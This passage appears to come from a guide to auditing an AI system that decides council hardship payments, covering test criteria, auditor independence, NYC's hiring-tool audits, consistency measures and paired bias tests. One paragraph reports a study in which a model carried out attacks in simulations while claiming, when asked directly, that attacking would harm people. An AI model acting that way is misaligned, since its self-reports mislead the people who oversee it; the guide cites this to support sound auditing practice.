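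The department counts both grants and referrals as relief. If only grants counted, the auditor would mark the system down for correctly referring Mr Pratt, whose hardship is worse than Mrs Dunn's. The relation applies to the chance of relief rather than to a single answer, because the system may decide the same file differently on another run.

Dennis and Fisher show that some properties can hold even in dilemmas where people disagree on the right answer. In one example, a robot ranked its options by Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which put protecting people first, obeying orders second and protecting the robot itself third. They used model checking, in which a computer works through every possible run of a program, to confirm that whenever the robot chose to break the law on protecting itself, every alternative would have broken a more important law. This shows that the robot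 applied its ranking correctly, whether or not the ranking was a good one.

The ranking was checked using scenarios in which people agree on the answer. An uncrewed aircraft has to make an emergency landing, and the available sites may include an empty field, an empty road and a field full of people. Model checking confirmed that the aircraft would land on the road only if no empty field was available.

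These checks can be exhaustive because the programs' principles are written in explicit logic. Nobody can work through every letter a tenant might write. Dennis and Fisher accept that ordinary testing may be the only option for systems that learn from data, but they think it still helps to know which properties to test for.

One weakness of relations is that a system that refuses everyone satisfies all of them. Relations can also have exceptions. For example, "a new job must never lower the chance of a grant" fails for a tenant who is moving to another city. The auditor should show each proposed relation to the panel and ask for a case where it ought to fail.

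### Requirements on process

The department might also require the system to consider every document before it refuses anyone. A tenant has good reason to object if nobody considered her employer's letter, even if the decision is defensible. But an auditor cannot observe a model considering a document. Even if a log shows that the software passed the letter to the model, and the model mentions the letter in its reasons, the letter may not have affected the decision.

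The auditor can test whether the system used the documents properly. Suppose the system granted the payment in 40 files where, according to the panel, a single document justified the grant. The auditor would alter that document in each file so that it no longer justified the grant. In Ms Reed's file, for example, the auditor would replace the employer's letter with one saying that the cut in hours is permanent. If the system still grants the payment in 15 of the 40 altered files, it is not using those documents properly.

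A system can do well on this test and still make bad decisions, because it can consider everything and weigh it badly. An audit therefore needs a criterion for the decisions themselves as well as requirements on process.

### Choosing an auditor

Whoever applies these criteria has to be free to report that the system failed. New York City's law on automated hiring tools has a workable test of independence. Under the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), auditors are not independent if they work for the employer or the vendor, if they helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, or if they have a significant financial interest in either company. A similar test would exclude the hardship system's provider and the team that wrote its instructions.

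It would also exclude the council's own internal auditors, because they work for the council. Diakopoulos is more flexible and holds that an internal audit's value depends on the power and independence of the unit doing it. Internal auditors who report to the chief executive could reasonably examine the housing department. If they reported to the head of housing, they would be judging their own manager's project.

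The New York guidance also allows vendors to arrange independent audits of their own tools. An auditor with no shares in the vendor still has a reason to be lenient if it wants to be hired again the next year. The council could reduce this pressure by having its audit committee choose the auditor, pay a fixed fee and appoint the auditor for three years.

An organisation can pay for an audit and still receive a harsh report. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* describes a civil rights audit that Facebook commissioned in 2018 under pressure from Congress and campaigners. The final report in 2020 called some of the company's decisions "significant setbacks for civil rights". But Facebook could choose which recommendations to accept, and its chief operating officer said it would not make every change. The hardship report should therefore go to the audit committee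 as well as the head of housing, and the committee should be able to suspend automatic refusals.

The organisation should not choose its own criterion either. The same paper reports that Google submitted a privacy assessment suggesting perfect compliance for a period when several courts ruled against it. Such assessments, which US regulators often require after privacy violations, test a company against its own goals.

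Diakopoulos treats submitting inputs and seeing the outputs as the minimum access for an audit. The hardship auditor needs to do this on the same set-up that decides real requests, with the same instructions and filters, and also needs the stored files and decisions. Some information, such as which version of the model was running, may have to come from the provider, so the department should secure the auditor's right to it when it signs the contract.

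The auditor also has to know that a system exists. New York City relies on its agencies to declare the AI tools they use, according to a state report covered by City & State New York (2026).

### Local Law 144, an audit without a pass mark

New York City began enforcing its hiring law, Local Law 144, in July 2023. Employers that use certain automated tools to assess candidates must obtain a bias audit every year and publish a summary. The auditor calculates the tool's selection rate for each sex and race, then divides each rate by the highest rate. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the women's ratio is 0.8. US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule.

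Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces it, confirms that the law doesn't require employers to take any specific action because of audit results, though other laws still prohibit discrimination. For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected the 116 audits they could find from the law's first 16 months. In 53% of them, at least one ratio was below 0.8, and those employers could all comply with the law by publishing the figure.

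Many of the figures were also uncertain, because 83% of the audits lacked the sex or race of some applicants. Suppose the tool also assessed 20 people of unknown sex. If all 20 were women and none advanced, the women's selection rate would be 40 out of 120, and the ratio would fall to 0.67. If all 20 advanced, the rate would be 60 out of 120, and the ratio would be 1. Gerchick and colleagues calculated such limits for the published audits and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8 under the worst assumption. The share was 28% if the applicants with missing data had the same mix of backgrounds as the others, which is probably more realistic.

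The city set no requirements for test data, "to allow for flexibility". Some auditors generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, and such scores do not measure how a tool treats anyone. The law also lets auditors pool data from several employers, so readers often could not tell how much of it came from the company that published the audit.

Employers have considerable freedom to decide whether the law applies to them. It covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion, and the city's rules interpret this narrowly. A tool qualifies, for example, if its output carries more weight than any other criterion. An employer that gives the tool's score and an interview equal weight could conclude that it needs no audit. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 of the required notices to candidates.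 Outsiders could not tell which of the other employers had broken the law and which had no tool that it covered.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law. According to the law firm DLA Piper's summary, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. When they tested the city's telephone helpline, 75% of their calls about hiring tools never reached the department.

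In *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, Timko and Schmidt add that the 17 problems concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and public posting. They write for DCI Consulting, which conducts such audits. The gap between one problem and 17 cannot be due only to the law's wording, since the department had not used its own review workbook or consulted the city's technology office. The department has since accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to start looking for violations that no one has complained about.

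### What vague wording allowed in DNA audits

*Compliant But Unsatisfactory* examined audits of STRmix, a program that US forensic laboratories use to interpret DNA samples. STRmix estimates how much better a sample fits the theory that a suspect contributed to it than the theory that he did not. Before using such a program in real cases, a laboratory has to test it on samples from known contributors. The 2020 standard ASB 018 sets requirements for these tests.

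The study compared five audit reports with ASB 018 and found that, on a generous reading, all five complied. Three of them predated it, so it had evidently not required those laboratories to change much. The reports nevertheless fell well short of what its drafters seem to have wanted, and the study traces many of the gaps to particular words:

| Wording in ASB 018 | What it allowed |
|---|---|
| "Address" accuracy and sensitivity | Reporting results without first saying what would be acceptable. One laboratory missed true contributors up to 16% of the time and called its results expected |
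| "Consider" the effect of a wrong number of contributors | Noting whether the program's estimate rose or fell, without measuring how much less accurate it became |
| Perform "sufficient" studies | Testing consistency on a single four-person sample, where another laboratory used eight samples |
| Determine "limitations", with no definition | Recording errors without ruling out any type of sample |

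ASB 018 also defines the system as software and hardware, which leaves out the analyst. Analysts must tell the program how many people contributed to a sample, and in one audit they underestimated the number in 25 of 40 five-person samples. Two other laboratories gave the program the true number, which nobody knows in a real case. Many requirements do not specify who must do the work, and several reports contain signs that STRmix's developers did some or all of the audit.

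These gaps can affect trials. One US court treated a program's compliance with such requirements as a reason to admit its results as evidence.

The hardship department can avoid similar problems by wording its criteria so that an outsider could tell whether the system has met them:

1. In a sample of 300 files, at most six decisions may fall outside the range that three of the five panel members would defend.
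2. A refusal counts as a failure if the tenant's case is at least as strong as a precedent that ruled out refusal, unless the panel agrees on a difference that justifies it.
3. Making a tenant's hardship worse, with nothing else changed, must not turn relief into refusal more often than resubmitting the same file does.
4. When the auditor reverses the document that justified a grant, the system must withdraw the grant in at least 38 of 40 files.

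The department also writes down that the auditor, not the provider, chooses the files and runs the tests. If the system misses any of the four, automatic refusals stop until it passes a new audit.

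## Measuring how predictable the system is

To apply the department's criterion about worsening hardship, the auditor has to find out how often resubmitting an unchanged file changes the decision. The auditor can also reword files without changing their substance to see whether the decision changes, and ask people to predict decisions on files they have not seen. For all three measurements, the auditor only needs to be able to submit files and read the decisions. Nobody has to know the right answer, so the auditor can take these measurements before the panel of officers has met.

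### Submitting the same file again

The auditor draws 200 files at random from a year's requests, including those that the rules settle, and submits each one several times to the set-up that decides real cases. The auditor gives every copy a new reference number and checks that each submission reaches the model, because the system will look perfectly stable if the software stores earlier answers and returns them for files it has already processed. The auditor also spreads the runs over busy and quiet hours, because the load on the provider's servers can affect the result.

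Here p is the chance that the system grants the payment on a given file, and for now referrals and refusals both count as "not granted". Suppose the system always grants the payment on 80 of the files (p = 1), never grants it on another 80 (p = 0), and grants it half the time on the remaining 40 (p = 0.5).

Two runs on the same file disagree if the first grants and the second does not, or the other way round. The chance of this is p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p, or 2p(1 − p), which is 50% for the 40 unstable files and zero for the rest. The flip rate is the average over all 200 files:

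flip rate = mean of 2p(1 − p) = (40 × 0.5) / 200 = 10%

If the department ran all 40,000 requests a second time, about 4,000 would get a different decision. The rules settle a different 4,000 requests, and those decisions never change, so about 11% of the 36,000 decisions left to the model's judgement would change.

The auditor can also work out how much of the variation in decisions comes from the files and how much from chance. Score a grant as 1 and anything else as 0. The variance of these scores then splits into two parts:

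total variance = Var(p) + mean of p(1 − p)

The first part measures how much the chance of a grant differs between cases, and the second measures how much decisions vary between runs of the same case. The average p is 0.5, so the total variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. In 160 of the 200 files, p differs from the average by 0.5, a squared distance of 0.25, and in the other 40 it equals the average. The first part, Var(p), is therefore (160 × 0.25) / 200 = 0.20. The second part, which is always half the flip rate, is (40 × 0.25) / 200 = 0.05. So 80% of the variation comes from differences between the tenants' files and 20% from chance.

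The flip rate can mislead without this split. A system that ignores the files and grants 2% of requests at random has a flip rate of only 3.9% (2 × 0.02 × 0.98), which looks better than the hardship system's 10%. But p is the same for every tenant, so Var(p) is zero and chance accounts for all the variation.

Two systems with the same flip rate may also need different remedies. Suppose that, instead of 40 files in 200 having an even chance of either decision, every file had a 5.3% chance of getting the opposite of its usual decision. The flip rate would again be 10%, but the department could cut it to about 1.6% by running each file three times and taking the majority decision. That would do nothing for the 40 files with an even chance, because a majority of three coin tosses is as random as one toss. The department would do better to send those files to an officer.

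To tell these situations apart, the auditor needs more than two runs per file. Two runs give a fair estimate of the overall flip rate, but half of the 40 unstable files will get the same decision both times. With ten runs, the chance that such a file gets the same decision every time is about 0.2%. The auditor can then count the pairs of runs that disagree, as with the officers on Ms Reed's file. Ten runs make 45 pairs, and if seven runs result in a grant and three do not, 21 of the pairs (47%) disagree.

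Counting referrals and refusals together as non-grants hides flips between the two, and Mr Pratt would care a great deal which he got. With three possible decisions, the chance that two runs disagree is 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities. A file that the system grants half the time, refers 30% of the time and refuses 20% of the time has a 62% chance of flipping (1 − 0.25 − 0.09 − 0.04). For the criterion about worsening hardship, the auditor counts only flips between relief and refusal.

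People are inconsistent too. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026), a paper on chat-based exams, cites research on a clinical exam for UK doctors in which differences in examiners' strictness alone changed about 4% of pass or fail results. It also cites a study in which 28 people graded programming work with a shared rubric. They hardly agreed with one another, and individual graders were inconsistent when they marked the same work again. The 4% comes from comparing different examiners, while the 10% flip rate comes from comparing a system with itself, so the two figures are not directly comparable. The department can get a fairer comparison by having its officers decide some of their own files again a few months later, with the names changed.

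### Changing the wording

The department could remove most of these flips by setting the temperature to zero, which turns off the random draw. This would not make the decisions less sensitive to wording, and it can make borderline decisions more sensitive.

Suppose the model gives one tenant's letter a 0.52 probability of a grant. If she had written "I'm skint" instead of "I have no money", the probability would have been 0.48. With random draws, her choice of words changes her chance of a payment by four percentage points. At temperature zero, she always gets the grant if she writes "I have no money" and never gets it if she writes "I'm skint". The flip rate is zero, even though the outcome depends on her wording. Real systems are more complicated, because a model usually writes some text before it reaches a decision, but the principle is the same. Turning off the random draw guarantees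 the same output for the same text, apart from rounding differences, but a slightly different text may still get a different decision.

Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Not ready for the bench*, tested how much models' answers depend on the form of a question when chance plays no part. They used 138 short insurance disputes modelled on real contracts. In one, a policy covers a car and its accessories, an accident damages the driver's satellite navigation unit, and the question is whether an ordinary speaker of English would call the unit an accessory. They gave each dispute to 15 models with nine versions of the final question. Some versions reversed "yes or no" to "no or yes", some asked whether the driver was not covered, some asked whether the model agreed or disagreed with a statement, and two offered options A and B in different orders.

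In 2,061 of the 2,070 combinations of a model and a dispute, the model decided that the loss was covered when asked one version of the question and not covered when asked another.

GPT-4, the strongest model in the test, was more consistent than that result suggests. It gave the same verdict under at least seven of the nine versions in 125 of the 138 disputes, whereas one small Llama model split five to four in 129. Several versions contained a negation, which language models often handle badly. Without the four most troublesome versions, about a third of the combinations were fully consistent. None of the 15 models was a reasoning model, which works through intermediate steps before answering, and Purushothama and colleagues accept that newer models may do better. But they also cite a study by Andrew Blair-Stanek and Benjamin Van Durme, who found that commercial models with a reasoning step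 gave unstable answers to legal questions even when the prompt stayed the same.

Some models were consistent because they gave almost every dispute the same answer. On the plain yes-or-no question, six of the 15 did this for at least 127 of the 138 disputes. Purushothama and colleagues compare them to a stopped clock. A model stuck on one answer has a flip rate of zero, but the fault again shows up in Var(p), which is also close to zero.

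The study changed the question but kept the facts the same. In the housing department, the question is part of the instructions, which stay fixed until somebody edits them. An edit that looks harmless could therefore change many decisions, so the auditor should repeat the measurements after every edit. Purushothama and colleagues also warn of "prompt shopping", in which a user rephrases a question until the model gives the answer the user wants. An officer could do this by editing the instructions for a single case, so the department should not allow such edits.

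Tenants' letters vary with every request, so the auditor tests how much the wording affects decisions by having somebody rewrite each of the 200 letters in different words. Two officers who do not know the decisions then compare the versions and discard any pair in which a fact has changed. The auditor submits each remaining version ten times and counts how often a decision on one version differs from a decision on the other.

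Some of those disagreements would have occurred anyway, so the auditor has to subtract them. If the chance of a grant is p<sub>1</sub> on the original letter and p<sub>2</sub> on the rewritten one, then:

disagreement between versions = average flip rate of the two versions + (p<sub>1</sub> − p<sub>2</sub>)²

Suppose rewording a letter lowers its chance of a given decision from 0.9 to 0.4. The flip rate, which is how often two runs on the same version disagree, is 18% for the original and 48% for the rewrite, an average of 33%. A run on the original and a run on the rewrite disagree 58% of the time. The extra 25 points come from the wording and equal the square of the 0.5 difference in chance.

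Suppose the versions disagree 16% of the time over all 200 files, and each set of letters has a flip rate of 10%. Wording then accounts for six percentage points, or 2,400 requests a year. Rewriting could produce this difference by completely reversing the decision on 12 files, or by shifting the chance of a grant by 0.5 on 48 files. The auditor can tell which from the ten runs per version. The auditor should also check the direction of the changes. A system that grants fewer payments to people who write plainly is treating them unfairly, while changes in both directions look more like noise.

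### Better arguments and a different order

A tenant who gets help from an advice centre may send the same facts in a much more persuasive letter. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, measured how much skilled advocacy affects models that act as judges. They used 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which the real judges had disagreed, so competent people could defend either result. Four language models, acting as advocates, wrote 1,200 arguments for the two sides. In each of about 24,000 trials, one of 20 model configurations decided a case after receiving one argument for each party, always from different advocates.

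Each advocate appeared on both sides of the cases at random. If a judge model ignored the quality of the arguments, every advocate would win about half the time. Suttle and Lillis therefore define persuadability for a pair of advocates as the distance from an even split:

persuadability = |m<sub>1</sub> − m<sub>2</sub>| / 2n

Here m<sub>1</sub> and m<sub>2</sub> are the numbers of cases each advocate won, and n is the number of trials between them. If one advocate wins 75 of 100 trials, the persuadability is (75 − 25) / 200 = 0.25.

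Every configuration was persuadable to some extent. Across all pairs, the stronger advocate won between 58% and about 70% of the time, depending on the judge model. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won between 63% and just over 90% of the time. Some of this persuadability may be proper, because a judge ought to respond to a good argument. Weaker advocates did slightly better when they had a summary of the real lawyers' arguments, so the legal content had some influence, but only a small one.

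Changing the order of the parties and their arguments has no legal significance, but in a follow-up test it changed the winner in 11% to 58% of trials. When the models decided the cases repeatedly without any arguments, 71% to 97% of runs, depending on the model, gave the model's usual result for the case. Suttle and Lillis conclude from this comparison that order matters more than ordinary instability in almost all the models.

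The flip-rate formula makes that conclusion less secure for some of the models. Gemini 3.1 Pro, with the larger of its two thinking budgets, gave its usual result in 92% of runs. At that rate, two runs disagree between 8% and 15% of the time, depending on whether the unusual results are concentrated in a few cases or spread evenly. Reversing the order changed its result in 11% of trials, so chance could explain all of those changes. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with its larger budget, gave its usual result in 97% of runs, which implies 3% to 6% disagreement. Reversing the order changed 18% of its results, so order almost certainly affected it. The comparison is rough, because adding arguments may itself make a model less stable.

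Suttle and Lillis also ran a test that is closer to the department's situation, because a hardship request has no opposing advocate. They asked each model to decide a case from the facts alone, then gave it an argument only for the side it had decided against. The share of decisions that changed ranged from 7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 93% for Qwen3-32B, both at their fuller reasoning settings. GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning had seemed the hardest to persuade when both sides argued, but it changed 82% of its decisions when only one side did. It was also the model with the 58% figure for reversed order. It had apparently resisted the better advocates because it could not tell good arguments from bad ones.

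The department can run its own version by asking a housing adviser to make 50 letters as persuasive as possible without adding any facts. If the system grants many more of the improved letters than of the originals, tenants with access to an adviser have an advantage unrelated to their hardship.

### Why one accuracy score hides inconsistency

Providers often publish the share of questions that a model answered correctly on a single try. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this can leave out. Its 544 questions are easy for people, such as how many mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them, and are grouped into 136 families of four close variants. Kelly and colleagues tested whether 18 models could answer a question correctly once, and whether they stayed right across repeated tries and all the variants in a family.

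The five best models got 96% to 98% of questions right on a single try. When a family of questions counted only if the model was consistently right, their scores averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Some gap is unavoidable, since a model that is right 97% of the time, independently on each try, gets four in a row right only about 89% of the time. Weaker models did much worse. Across all 18 models, the gap between the share of families solved at least once and the share solved consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

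Kelly and colleagues chose starting questions that at least one model in a trial group had answered wrongly, so difficult questions are more common in the exam than in ordinary use. Tasks that depend on reading images produced 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less on them than on text. If tenants send the department photographs of their payslips, a misread figure could change a decision that would have been stable had the figure arrived as text. The auditor should include several photographs of the same payslip among the repeated files.

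### Predicting decisions on unseen files

Running files through the system again, both unchanged and reworded, shows how consistent it is, but people may still be unable to predict a consistent system's decisions. To test whether they can, the auditor recruits forecasters, such as officers who have worked with the system for six months and advisers who help tenants apply. The forecasters study 300 old files with the system's decisions attached, then predict whether it will grant the payment on each of the 200 new files.

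Chance limits how accurately anyone can predict the system's decisions. Suppose a forecaster knew p for every file. She would predict all 160 stable files correctly. She could only guess on the 40 unstable files, and would get 20 of them right on average. Her expected accuracy would be 180 out of 200, or 90%. Nobody can beat this on average, though a lucky forecaster might reach 92% on a particular set of files.

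There is also a baseline. The system grants half of the requests, so somebody who predicted a grant every time would be right 50% of the time without reading anything. If an officer scores 84%, the share of the predictable part that she has captured is:

(84 − 50) / (90 − 50) = 34 / 40 = 85%

The baseline has to reflect how often the system makes its most common decision. If the system refused 88% of requests, an officer who predicted its decisions with 84% accuracy would do worse than someone who always predicted refusal.

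The auditor learns more by asking for probabilities than by asking for a yes or no. An officer who gives the unstable files a 50% chance of a grant has recognised which ones they are. The auditor can score each forecast by the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a grant as 1 and anything else as 0. Someone who always says 50% averages 0.25, and a forecaster who knew every p would average 0.05. The first figure is the total variance and the second is the part between runs, so a forecaster who does better than always saying 50% can expect an average between the two.

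Setting the temperature to zero raises the ceiling but may not help the forecasters. Each of the 40 unstable files would now have a fixed decision, so a perfect forecaster could get all 200 right. But if those decisions depend on small details of wording, the officer would still have to guess and would still score about 84%. Her share of the predictable part would fall from 85% to 68% (34 / 50).

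The auditor can compare the officers' predictions with those of a simple formula that uses only income, rent and arrears. If the formula predicts the decisions as well as the officers do, the letters may have little influence on the system. The auditor might also show some forecasters the reasons the system gave for its earlier decisions, to see whether they predict better with them.

Asking the system what it would do is a poor substitute for submitting real files and checking its decisions. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a study for the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, found that a model often carried out attacks in simulated situations where it answered, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. If an officer asks the hardship system whether it refuses people on irregular contracts, it may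 likewise give a reassuring answer that does not match its decisions. The auditor can still treat such answers as one more set of forecasts and score them.

### When circumstances change

Forecasts that are accurate on this year's files may be less accurate on next year's. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) prove how little past behaviour can guarantee about behaviour in new conditions. They consider an agent that chooses the decision it expects to have the best outcome, according to its internal model of the world. An observer can record the agent's decisions and their results but cannot inspect the model. Bellot and colleagues assume that the agent is "grounded", meaning that its expectations about the effects of each decision are correct in the environment where the observer has watched it.

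An agent can be weakly or strongly predictable in a new situation. It is weakly predictable if the observer can rule out at least one decision because it would be inferior under every internal model that fits the evidence. It is strongly predictable if the observer can rule out every decision except one. An auditor would often settle for weak predictability. For example, it is valuable to know that a system will never refuse a certain kind of tenant, even if nobody can tell whether it will grant or refer.

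Bellot and colleagues give the example of a medical system that chooses between two treatments. The observer knows how each treatment works for patients with different blood pressure. The system then has to treat people who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at a level that 40% of the earlier patients had. Bellot and colleagues construct two internal models that both fit everything the observer has seen. In one model, the first treatment would now succeed for 80% of patients and the second for 20%, while in the other, the first would succeed for 40% and the second for 80%. The system would choose the first treatment if it used the first model and the second treatment if it used the other, and the observer can't determine which model it uses from any amount of past data.

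Their first theorem gives the exact condition under which an observer can rule out a decision after a known change of this kind. If the outcome is simply good or bad and the observer has no other facts about the case, the condition for ruling out decision B in favour of decision A comes down to:

P<sub>A</sub>(z and good) + P<sub>B</sub>(z and bad) > 1

Here z is the new condition. The first term is the share of earlier cases that had z and a good outcome under A, and the second is the share that had z and a bad outcome under B. In the medical example, the sum is 0.6 for ruling out the second treatment and 0.2 for ruling out the first, so the observer can rule out neither. Neither term can be larger than the share of earlier cases with z. If the decision does not affect that share, the observer can rule something out only when more than half of the earlier cases had z. The guarantee therefore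 covers changes that make a common condition universal, but not those that make a rare condition normal.

A later theorem covers the case where an agent knows something has changed but nobody can specify how. The observer then cannot rule out any decision, however much past behaviour is on record. But other results show that watching the agent in several different environments, or having data about the new population, narrows the range of internal models that fit.

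Bellot and colleagues also show that behaviour alone cannot reveal whether an agent considers its decisions fair, if fairness means that a person would have done equally well as a member of another group. An auditor can still measure how the system treats different groups, which matters more to tenants than any intentions the system might have.

The theorems concern what an observer can prove, but an observer may often forecast correctly without proof. They also assume an agent with a coherent model of the world and a goal that the observer can measure. Bellot and colleagues relax these assumptions and get weaker guarantees. It is unclear whether a language model that processes hardship requests resembles such an agent, but a messier system is unlikely to be easier to predict.

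The hardship auditor has one advantage over their observer, the ability to invent files and submit them. Suppose the government announces a new benefit for people whose employers have cut their hours. Past decisions cannot show how the system will treat tenants who receive it, but the auditor can write 100 files that mention the benefit, run each one ten times, and have the forecasters predict the results. This works for changes that somebody has anticipated. After an unexpected change, such as the closure of the town's largest employer, the department should repeat the measurements on the first few hundred requests.

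### Training a model to forecast another

Running every file ten times takes a lot of computation if the model writes thousands of words of reasoning before each decision. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (Levy, Goldberg and Cooper Stickland, 2026) trains a second model to predict a reasoning model's behavior from a single run. The second model estimates how likely the reasoning model is to give the same answer again, and how much removing each part of the input would lower the chance of that answer. For the housing department, these estimates would give the risk that a decision flips when the file is rerun and the influence of, for example, the employer's letter.

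Levy and colleagues created the training data without human labeling by running the reasoning model ten times on each question and another ten times on each version with one part missing. The forecaster starts as a copy of the reasoning model and learns to output the estimates instead of an answer.

They compared the forecaster with GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which read the same reasoning and made their own estimates. The score was a rank correlation, where 1 means that the estimates put all the cases in the right order and 0 means no relation. For a small model called Qwen3.5-2B, the results were as follows:

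| Forecaster | Same answer on another run | Effect of removing part of the input |
|---|---|---|
| Trained forecaster | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.27 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.22 | 0.42 |

The trained forecaster also used less than a ten-thousandth of the estimated computation. The two larger models' low scores suggest that people and machines cannot easily tell from a system's written reasoning how firm its answer is.

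The forecasters did not transfer well to new kinds of task. Levy and colleagues trained one on two sets of questions and tried it on a third, for a different reasoning model, OLMo-3-7B-Think. Its correlations for repeated answers were between 0.01 and 0.24. Brief extra training on the new questions raised these to between 0.19 and 0.54. A department that wanted such a forecaster would therefore have to train it on hardship files. The department would also need the model's full reasoning and preferably a copy of the model, which many commercial providers do not supply.

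For short hardship letters, running the system again is probably the better choice. If one run costs 5p, a second run on all 40,000 requests costs £2,000 a year. The two decisions would differ for about half of the requests with an even chance of a grant, and the department could send every file with conflicting decisions to an officer.

### What the results mean for the audit

If the flip rate is high, the auditor has to run every test file several times. Suppose the panel has ruled out refusal for a tenant and the system refuses her in one run out of ten. A single run would miss this 90% of the time. When a change to a file seems to alter the decision, the auditor also has to check that the new decision comes up more often than it does with the unchanged file. If the flip rate is low, one or two runs per file are enough, and the auditor can spend the money on testing more files.

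If the forecasters predict most of what is predictable, the auditor can ask them to write down the patterns they relied on and compare these with the department's policy. Tenants' advisers could also use the patterns to tell people whether an application is worth making. If the forecasters do badly on a system that rarely flips, its decisions depend on something they have not noticed. The auditor then cannot infer much about an untested file from the tested ones, and needs a larger random sample of real requests.

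Predictable decisions can still be wrong, as with a system that refuses everyone. Its baseline and ceiling would both be 100%, so the auditor could not calculate what share of the predictable part forecasters had captured.

The panel should review the 40 unstable files early. If its members would defend either decision on a file, the system is choosing at random between acceptable answers, and the department must decide whether to let chance settle who gets the money. If they agree that only a grant is acceptable, the system is wrongly refusing that tenant half the time. Ten such files among the 200 would mean about 1,000 wrong decisions a year, and a test that ran each file once would miss the problem in about half of the ten.

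## Choosing the cases to test

Ten yes-or-no features of a hardship request, such as whether the tenant has children or has changed jobs, can combine in 1,024 ways, and tenants could word a letter about each combination in countless ways. The panel of officers can judge a few hundred files, and the department might pay for 100,000 runs of the system at 5p each. Neither comes close to covering everything a tenant could send, so the auditor has to choose cases, and that choice limits which failures the audit can detect.

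A random sample of past requests contains mostly ordinary cases. If one tenant in 2,000 is both self-employed and recently bereaved, 200 random files will probably include no such tenant. The auditor can supplement the sample by changing one feature at a time, combining features systematically, replaying real requests in bulk, or searching for failures.

### Changing one feature at a time

A paired test uses two versions of one case that differ in a single feature. Researchers developed the method to study discrimination by employers and landlords, who can usually give some other reason for rejecting a particular person. Since the 1960s they have sent out matched applicants or written applications and compared the responses. In a 2004 study, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented résumés. Résumés with distinctively White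 names received 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names.

A single pair of requests that differ only in the name proves very little if the system may decide the same file differently another day. Suppose the auditor takes 400 hardship requests and makes two copies of each, one with a typically English name and one with a typically Pakistani name. The system treats both copies alike in 340 pairs. In the other 60, it grants the payment for only one copy, the one with the English name in 40 pairs and the one with the Pakistani name in 20.

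Some of these disagreements would have occurred without any change of name. A flip rate of 10% predicts about 40 of them, split evenly, with 20 in each direction. McNemar's test checks whether the split is too uneven to be chance. It ignores the 340 pairs with matching decisions, because they contain no information about which name does better. If the name had no effect, each of the other 60 would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. With b and c as the numbers of pairs in each direction, the test statistic is:

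χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = (20 − 1)² / 60 ≈ 6.0

If names made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur in about 1% of such tests (p ≈ 0.01). The net shift is (40 − 20) / 400, or 5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1 to 9 points. If 6,000 tenants a year have Pakistani names, the best estimate is that 300 of them miss a grant because of their name, but the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 75 to 525.

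The total number of disagreements matters as well as the split. If the 60 pairs had split 30 to 30, McNemar's test would have detected nothing, but there would still be 20 more disagreements than the flip rate predicts. The name might be helping some tenants and harming others, for example helping women and harming men. The flip rate is a slightly unfair baseline, though, because even an irrelevant change to the text, such as a new name, can tip a close decision. The auditor can get a better baseline by also submitting pairs with two different English names.

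Small shifts take far more pairs to detect. With a flip rate of 10%, the auditor needs about 3,800 pairs for even a 50% chance of detecting a shift of one percentage point.

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) had enough pairs to find effects of that size. They matched invented candidates to about 6,000 real job advertisements and gave both candidates in each pair the same education and work history. They then asked 14 language models for a one-word decision on whether to call each candidate. Each model, run at temperature zero, judged 24,024 pairs in which one candidate had a Black name and the other a White name.

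GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, called only the White candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black candidate in 443. This is a net gap of 2.1 percentage points in favour of White names, larger than the 1.6-point gap that an earlier field experiment found among 108 of the largest US companies. None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured White names. Nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, although two of these nine results are no longer significant after correcting for the number of models tested. Most of the newer models also favoured women, while GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men.

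Gao and colleagues suggest that later safety training reversed the bias. They did not test the effect of training directly, and they had only one model from 2023, so they cannot show that other models of its generation behaved the same way. But the results show that an auditor should not assume which group a model disadvantages. McNemar's test suits this because it allows for a shift in either direction.

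Other audits disagree even about whether names matter. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, suspected that some of this disagreement came from how auditors ask the question. An earlier study of charitable aid had reported that the same models favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking several together. Vohra and Ravikiran looked for the same reversal in hiring, lending and emergency medicine by sending 40,726 requests to five current models. None of the 36 comparisons between groups that they had planned in advance showed a reliable effect of the name once they corrected for the number of comparisons.

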